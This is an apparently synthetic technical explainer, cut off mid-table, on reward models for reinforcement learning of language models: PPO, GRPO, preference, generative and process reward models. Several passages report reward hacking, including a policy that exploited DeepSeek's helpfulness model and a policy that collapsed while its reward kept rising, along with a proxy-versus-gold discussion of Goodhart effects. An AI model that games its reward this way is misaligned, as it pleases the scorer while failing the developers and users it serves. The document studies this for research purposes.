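# Learned reward models as the training signal in reinforcement learning, and rule-based rewards as fallback and comparison

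## How a score on a response changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did, and changing it so that high-scoring actions become more common. Developers of large language models apply it late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) separates two uses. One fits the model to human preferences, which are largely about style and hard to specify. The other improves performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can verify the result. The training method is nearly the same for both, but the scores come from different sources.

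A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model generates a response by repeatedly drawing a token from these probabilities and appending it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, anything that assigns probabilities to actions in this way is called a policy, so the model being trained is the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's billions of adjustable parameters. Training moves probability from some responses to others, and it can only use responses that the policy sometimes produces.

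### One training step

The training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy samples one or more responses to each. A scorer gives every response a number, the reward. The program then subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward expected on that prompt, from each reward to get the response's advantage. Finally, it adjusts the policy's parameters slightly so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The next training step samples from the updated model.

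*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. That comes to about 5.3 million scored responses, far more than people could grade by hand while the training waits, so the scorer has to be automatic.

This report covers three kinds of scorer. A preference reward model is a second model, trained on comparisons between responses to predict which one people would prefer, and it gives the whole response one score. A process reward model scores each step of the response's reasoning. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program, such as one that checks the answer against a known correct answer or runs a test suite.

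### The policy gradient and its baseline

The update follows the policy gradient, which in its commonest form is one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J$ is the policy's average reward, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes response $y$ more likely, and $A$ is the advantage. Each sampled response contributes a step in its own direction, scaled by its advantage. If the advantage is negative, the step goes the opposite way and makes the response less likely.

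Training does not require differentiating the scorer, that is, computing how the reward would change if the response changed slightly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) says that policy-gradient methods are used on language models because neither the sampling nor the reward is differentiable. The scorer can therefore be either a neural network with billions of parameters or a ten-line program that returns 1 or 0.

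Subtracting a baseline, the usual reward for the prompt, removes much of the sampling noise from the update. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, uses the raw reward as $A$. Suppose four responses to one prompt earn 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. With raw rewards, each response's term in the update pushes its own probability up, even for the worst response. Probabilities must sum to one, so over many samples the 0.9 response gains at the expense of the others. In a single batch, though, a poor response can gain probability just because the policy happened to sample it.

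Subtracting a baseline also leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, provided that the baseline meets one condition. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) notes that it must not depend on the response being scored. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so the directions $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ average to zero over the policy's own samples. A baseline that is the same for all of them multiplies this average by a constant, so it contributes zero on average.

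Training on advantages, which measure each reward against the group of responses to the same prompt, can work much better than training on raw rewards. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on 1,800 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model started at 61.1% on the test problems and reached 63.6% with raw rewards and 72.7% with advantages. The gap was much narrower for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 41.1% with raw rewards and 43.3% with advantages, so the size of the benefit depends on the model.

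In the same experiments, Carrino and colleagues tested whether pushing a model away from its worse responses matters. They set every negative advantage to zero, so that the model learned only from its better responses. This made little difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 70.6%, compared with 71.0% when the negative advantages were kept. But a 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.5% before training to 35.6%, whereas the full method raised it to 50.9%.

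### PPO: a value model supplies the baseline

Two algorithms dominate current practice, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) uses them as examples of training with and without a learned baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older one, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a language model, each token counts as one action.

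PPO trains a value model alongside the policy. The value model takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that token. If the value model predicted 0.6 and the final reward is 1, the token gets an advantage of 0.4. Because the prediction can change from token to token, tokens in the same response can have different advantages.

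PPO also limits how far the policy moves on one batch of samples. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective further, and neither does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%. The clip lets a program take several update steps on the same samples without ruining the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty.

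Clipping seems to matter less for language models. Carrino and colleagues reached 72.7% with a version without clipping, slightly above the 71.0% they got with the full method, which includes it. DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, arguing that a low value cuts off the gradient for too many tokens.

The bigger drawback of PPO is the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. With a learned scorer and a reference model (explained below), the program has to hold four models, according to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026). The value model's predictions are also hard to get right. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a long chain of reasoning often revises or contradicts its beginning, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward. In the paper's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than its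 rival at the usual value of 0.95 for $\lambda$, a setting that controls how much the advantage relies on the value model's later predictions. At 1.0, where those later predictions are not used, PPO nearly caught up. That fits the paper's explanation, though it is one comparison on one model.

### GRPO: the group supplies the baseline

The rival was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It drops the value model. The policy samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline:

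$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

For the four rewards above, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.287.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.35 | −1.22 |

(The standard deviation here divides the sum of squared differences by four, the number of responses. Dividing by three, the other common convention, would shrink every advantage by the same factor.) Every token in response A now gets an advantage of 1.57, whether it is in a good sentence or a bad one, because GRPO with one score per response gives all of a response's tokens the same advantage, as *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

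A response's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. Response B scored 0.4 and becomes slightly less likely. If the other three responses had each scored 0.1, B's 0.4 would have given it an advantage of 1.73. Adding 10 to every reward in the group would leave the advantages unchanged.

The group mean does not strictly meet the condition on baselines, because each response's own score is included in the mean subtracted from it, but the effect is small. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts the mean score of the other responses instead. This gives differences of 0.6, −0.07, −0.07 and −0.47, which are the third column of the table multiplied by four thirds.

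Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it discards how far apart the rewards were. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and so do rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. If a learned model produced the second set, the differences may be only noise, but the update gives them as much weight as the difference between a perfect response and a useless one. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

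When all the rewards in a group are identical, every difference from the mean is zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly zero. The group therefore provides no learning signal for the policy, whether the responses were all excellent or all hopeless.

A rule that returns only 1 or 0 often gives every response in a group the same score, which makes all their advantages zero. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, a group of 16 has about a 44% chance of containing no correct response. When exactly one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, so a rare success has a strong effect on the update. Another variant, DAPO, changes the sampling to counter these vanishing advantages. Learned scorers seldom return exact ties, so they mostly avoid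 this problem but are exposed to the noise problem instead.

### The KL penalty

Nothing so far stops the policy from drifting a long way from the model that training began with. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting point:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

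The divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under the trained policy than under the reference, averaged over responses sampled from the trained policy. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers and the reference gives each 50%, the divergence is zero for a policy that still gives them 50% each and about 0.37 for one that gives them 90% and 10%. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalises drift more heavily. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy among responses that a learned reward model can score reliably, though experiments have given mixed results on how well this works.

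PPO and GRPO apply the divergence penalty in different places. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, so it enters the advantage like any other part of the reward. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss, which the update minimises. DeepSeek's developers, who introduced GRPO, prefer its method for long reasoning because PPO's penalties add up over the response and may discourage length.

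Shah and colleagues found that GRPO's version of the penalty gives a biased gradient, meaning that even on average it points in a different direction from the gradient of the stated objective. Software that differentiates the loss treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it misses the part of the gradient that comes from the penalty changing which responses the policy samples. Their training runs with GRPO's version were still stable. Putting the plain log-ratio into the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and it also produced better models in their tests at 7 and 8 billion parameters.

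The penalty and PPO's clip compare the policy with different models. The clip compares it with the very recent version that produced the samples, so many small permitted changes can add up to a large one. The penalty compares it with the reference, which can also be updated during training. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a small coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained how much the policy changed within each 400-step stretch but set no fixed limit on its total change.

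### Selecting with a score instead of training on it

A scorer can improve responses without changing the model's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the scorer rates them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This extra computation is repeated for every prompt, and the choice is limited to what the model can write in $n$ attempts.

Selecting the best of $n$ responses does shift the distribution of what the user sees. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this shift as a divergence from the original model of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for 4 responses, 1.84 for 16, and only about 10 even for 60,000. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-$n$ to get the same improvement. Best-of-$n$ searches close to the original model, whereas each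 training step starts where the previous one ended, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A trained policy can therefore write responses that the original model would almost never have produced, and the scorer has to rate those too.

RAFT combines selection with training by fine-tuning the model to imitate the top-scoring response to each prompt, but it discards the scores of the other responses. Carrino and colleagues reached 67.0% accuracy with RAFT on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on the 0.5-billion-parameter model accuracy fell from 41.5% to 14.1%.

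### Proxy reward and gold reward

Training raises whatever score the scorer returns, which Lambert describes as "at best a proxy objective". The proxy reward is the score that training optimises, while the gold reward is the score that stands for what the developers want.

A company might want its callers' problems solved but pay its telephone staff by the number of calls they close per hour. Calls closed are the proxy, and problems solved are the gold. At first both rise, as staff stop wasting time between calls. Later, the quickest way to close more calls is to hang up on people with difficult problems, so the proxy keeps rising while the gold falls. Gao and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

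Developers can rarely measure the gold reward during training, because if they could compute it easily they would train on it. Gao and colleagues therefore built an artificial case in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. Rules are also proxies. A program that compares final answers, for example, gives full marks to a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. According to *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, neither PPO nor GRPO checks after an update whether the policy has actually improved, so neither has a separate way to detect a gap between the proxy and the gold reward.

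## Preference reward models: learning a score from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write a program that distinguishes good results from bad ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward function would have to measure how well the egg came out from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation might reward behaviour that nobody wants. But most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. They therefore proposed collecting such comparisons, training a neural network to predict them, and using the network's output as the reward.

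The raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds to choose a clip from each pair. Christiano and colleagues found that, in some domains, comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores and just as useful for learning. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the network scored the rest. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand.

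Ouyang, Wu and colleagues brought the method to general-purpose language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses for GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked responses generated by the models. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, though some of that gain comes from the imitation stage.

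### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A comparison only shows which response someone preferred, while the policy gradient needs a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the gap between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

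$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Elo ratings in chess work in the same way: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. To fit the scores, training minimises the average of the following loss, where $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one:

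$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each comparison raises the score of the rater's choice relative to the other response, with a gradient equal in size to one minus the probability that the model gave to that choice. The gradient is 0.12 if the rater's choice already scores 2 points higher and 0.88 if it scores 2 points lower, so the comparisons that the model ranks wrongly affect training most.

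The formula makes some assumptions about raters. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't represent a cycle in which raters prefer C to A. It also can't distinguish an unsure rater from a divided population, because a gap of 1 fits both one person who chooses A 73% of the time and a group in which 73% of people choose A. Raters also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

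### What a raw score means

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Scores of 3 and 2 predict a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and so do scores of 103 and 102. A raw score of 3 is therefore neither good nor bad until someone sets a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' example responses averaged 0.

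The constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same if the model added 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and nothing to the scores for another. If a poem scores 4 and an answer to a legal question scores 1, that does not show that the poem is the better response. The network's shared parameters probably keep these offsets from being arbitrary, but the loss does not make them consistent across prompts.

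GRPO's group mean cancels these offsets, while PPO's value model has to learn them. Filtering data by keeping every response that scores above a fixed threshold doesn't remove the offsets, so it may select for prompts more than for responses. Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the model's predictions. For example, doubling a score gap from 1 to 2 raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%.

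### The scalar head

A reward model usually starts as a language model. The last layer of a language model turns an internal vector of numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer and trained the model to output a single number instead. The replacement, called a scalar head, computes a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h$ is the internal vector, typically taken at the response's last token, when the model has processed the whole text. The constant $b$ cancels out of every comparison, so the loss cannot determine it.

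InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it scored responses from a policy with 175 billion. A larger reward model needed more compute, and its training could be unstable. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers asked each contractor to rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update fixed this.

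The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors who had supplied the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so no model could have come close to 100%.

### DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness and safety models

Another language model can also judge the comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* describes one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, both used for general requests such as writing and everyday questions.

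The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3. Language models can favour whichever response they see first, so the developers asked for four judgments of each pair, put the responses in random order each time, and averaged each response's scores. They kept only pairs whose averages differed by more than 1. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset so that the reward model could not just learn to favour longer responses. The model had the same architecture as R1, plus a scalar head.

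R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before its final answer. The helpfulness model scored only the answer, because the developers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

Discarding close pairs removes many unreliable labels, but it also means the reward model is never trained to distinguish responses of similar quality. GRPO uses the model's scores to rank several responses from the same policy to the same prompt, and these are often similar. Small differences between their scores may therefore be mostly noise, which GRPO would magnify when it divides by the standard deviation. The paper does not test this, but it does report that the policy learned to exploit the helpfulness model when trained on it for too long.

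The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. Each example was a single response with its label rather than a pair to compare, a setup known as pointwise training. Such training usually treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that the response is safe, so a score of zero means a probability of one half, and adding a constant to every score would change the predictions. This suits safety, which is judged against a fixed standard, because the safer of two dangerous responses is still dangerous. The model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, since the reasoning can also contain harmful content.

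Each general prompt belonged to one dataset or the other, and its responses received a score only from the corresponding model.

### Generative reward models and LLM judges

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its judgment as text, usually after an assessment of the responses. Developers also use general-purpose chat models this way, giving them only an instruction to judge, and call them LLM (large language model) judges. Writing the assessment takes extra computation for every response, which adds up over millions of samples.

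*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers have been moving towards generative reward models. A scalar model reduces many kinds of human judgment to one number and may come to rely on features, such as length or formatting, that merely accompany good answers. A generative model that reasons in writing can at least weigh the content explicitly.

Recent training set-ups use language models as judges in several ways. *RRC* (2026) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 comparisons, then used both kinds in GRPO. It used the annotators' written feedback as the assessments that the generative models learned from. In *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five grading criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5, for every prompt before training began. The criteria stayed fixed throughout the run.

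### How well benchmark accuracy predicts training results

Developers choose between reward models mostly by their accuracy on comparisons the models have not seen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the standard tests, with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25% right. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and staying on topic. Another set, with several equally good answers per prompt, checks whether the model strongly prefers one of them for no reason.

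The best reward model in that paper, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini did better on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but much worse at spotting answers that strayed from the question (80.5% against 98.4%).

Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models pick among finished responses. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

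Benchmark scores were a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, with PPO against 17 different reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different version of the Llama model than the policy had, and changing the settings did not close the gap. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

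The earlier paper *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) similarly found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used another reward model as the gold reward. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used for training, so unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the weak correlation. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the final policies.

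Two generative models that judge responses with almost the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the policies they train. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialised judge, with the general model Qwen3-14B. The two models' scores differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the stated reasons were unsound for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. One such reason praised a comforting message for its bullet points.

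The two judges differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Lai and colleagues provide better evidence in a second experiment, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to match reference explanations as well as verdicts. Its accuracy on that benchmark was almost the same as that of a judge trained on verdicts alone (73.1% against 72.9%), but its share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons was lower (34.6% against 44.6%). They report that judges trained this way produced better policies. One limitation is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether a judge's reasons matched them.

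In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that choose immediately. They trained both kinds at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used them to train policies for creative writing. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, and training made the one the judge preferred more likely. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Partly trained reasoning judges also sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones, despite being less accurate.

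This result is less secure than the count of seven out of eight suggests. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that, like the winning kind of judge, answered immediately. It was also trained in the same way, so it may share the same preferences. It learned from Reddit votes and agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so it is hard to tell how much the reasoning itself mattered.

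### Why accuracy and usefulness come apart

Accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some mistakes hardly affect training. Suppose a reward model ranks a terrible response above a bad one, and scores both below the policy's average. Both get negative advantages, so the policy learns to avoid them anyway. Shang and colleagues changed the accuracy measure to stop penalizing such errors, and the new measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better, though still weakly.

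They also proved that some reward errors help training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but much more common one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. Training on these rewards drew the policy to the mediocre response, where it stayed for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

The size of the score gaps also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) considered a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The training objective is then nearly flat, so the policy improves slowly. They proved that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of those scores to the power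 of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times as long. The variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so a reward model can work well for training one language model and poorly for another. GRPO's rescaling should offset some of this, but they report that the theory's implications held for GRPO as well.

Benchmarks also test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, while the policy's responses change during training. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. As training goes on, the policy begins to produce responses that were rare or absent in those comparisons. The reward model still scores them, but those scores have not been checked against human judgments.

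*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as covariate shift, in which people's preferences stay the same but the responses the reward model scores come from a different distribution. If a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, training finds the best approximation for the original comparisons. That approximation suits the policy's own samples only at the first step, so even unlimited data from the starting policy would not remove the problem.

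Covariate shift probably explains much of the contrast in Malik and colleagues' results, since best-of-16 selection stays closer to the original model than PPO does. It is a weaker explanation for the failures of reward models from a different lineage, because those failures seem to depend on a mismatch that exists before training begins.

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses reduces the shift, as the theory in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also implies. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare new clips throughout policy training and kept updating the reward model on their answers, which stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. With a language model, each round requires more labelling and further reward-model training.

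## Process reward models: scoring each step of the reasoning

A preference reward model and an answer checker both give one score to a whole response. Suppose a ten-line solution to a mathematics problem goes wrong on line eight and ends with the wrong answer. If GRPO gives the solution a negative advantage, it applies that advantage to every token, so the update makes the seven correct lines less likely along with the mistake. If two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right, the update can make both mistakes more likely. These effects partly average out over many samples, because correct lines appear more often in successful solutions, but long solutions need a lot of samples for that. The credit assignment problem is the task of working out which parts of a response are responsible for its score. A process reward model (PRM) addresses it by scoring each step separately.

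An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution reaches the correct answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that most sampled solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so the label "incorrect" adds little information. A label on each step shows where the solution went wrong.

### What counts as a step

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned their model to start a new line for each step, so a step was whatever stood between two line breaks. One of their problems asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. The answer is 14. Here is a solution with a mistake in it:

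1. Let the numerator be $x$, so the denominator is $3x-7$.
2. Then $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
3. So $5x = 2(3x-7)$.
4. So $5x = 6x-7$.
5. So $x = 7$.

Line 4 should end in 14, because the 2 multiplies the 7 as well. A model could have merged lines 3 and 4 into "cross-multiplying gives $5x = 6x-7$", and the valid cross-multiplication would then be labelled bad along with the error. It could also have split line 1 in two, which would add a good step but no mathematics. The same reasoning can therefore have four, five or six steps, depending only on the layout.

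Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that tokens have clear boundaries, but labelling each one by hand would cost too much. They add that correctness can be ambiguous, since a wrong step sometimes helps by ruling out an approach.

### Where the labels come from

**Human annotation.** Lightman and colleagues hired people to label solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative, so a correct step could still be marked negative if it was unreasonable in context or hard to verify. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them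 towards one route. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get the most from each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that had the wrong answer. Only 13% of the solutions in the main phase reached the correct answer, although 74% of the labelled steps were correct. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions at random needed about 2.6 times as much data as choosing them this way. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a screening test.

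**Continuations.** *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with sampling. A second language model, the completer, takes a solution up to the step being scored and finishes it $N$ times. A program then compares each final answer with the known correct one. The soft estimate of the step's quality is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard estimate is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. With $N = 8$, the researchers labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions without human annotation. They trained their PRM on the hard estimates because these work with a standard language-model training program.

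Suppose the completer gets eight tries from each of these partial solutions:

| Last step so far | Valid? | Correct finishes | Soft estimate | Hard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5x = 2(3x-7)$ | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| $5x = 6x-7$ | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| A valid first line on a problem too hard for the completer | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The one success in the second row might come from a continuation that put $x = 7$ back into the fraction, got 7/14 instead of 2/5, and started again. The hard estimate marks the error in the second row as good and the valid line in the third row as bad, and the soft estimate also ranks the error above the valid line. Both estimates measure how likely this completer is to finish correctly from a given step, which is related to the step's validity but not the same.

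Extra continuations can make the hard estimate less accurate. If the completer succeeds from a flawed step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of being labelled good with four continuations and a 57% chance with eight. *Math-Shepherd* reports a consistent result for 160 grade-school steps that the researchers labelled by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard estimate matched the human label 86% of the time, and agreement fell as $N$ rose. The PRM's actual training data came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight continuations, so the 86% figure does not describe it.

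Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, argue that the hard estimate overstates the chance of success, while the soft one understates it on difficult problems because a weak model rarely samples a correct solution. The soft estimate is right on average for the completer that produced it, though, and is too low only as a guide to what a stronger model could do from the same point. The amount of computation required is a more practical objection. Eight continuations from each of ten steps come to 80 per solution, and Yuan and colleagues put the computation for collecting such labels at 38.8 times that of training an ORM.

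**Model judgement.** Another model can also judge the steps directly. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, and counted a step as wrong if the large model gave the negative label a probability above 20%. This needs no continuations, but the smaller model learns the large model's mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags' contents then match. The large PRM wrongly accepted a solution that counted 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10.

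*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes attempts to make automatic labels more reliable, for example by combining several prompts or guiding the labelling with a reference. Program code allows a more reliable check because it can be compiled and tested. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) cites PRLCoder, a method that labels individual lines of code this way.

### Three meanings of a step score

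These methods produce numbers that papers all call process rewards, but the numbers can mean different things. Let $q_t$ be the chance of reaching the correct answer after step $t$, if the model continues from there. Yuan and colleagues distinguish the correctness of the step, the value of $q_t$, and the change $q_t - q_{t-1}$ that the step brought about. Suppose a model solves the fraction problem 80% of the time from scratch. The flawed solution might then look like this:

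| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Denominator is $3x-7$ | Yes | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 2. $x/(3x-7)=2/5$ | Yes | 0.90 | +0.05 |
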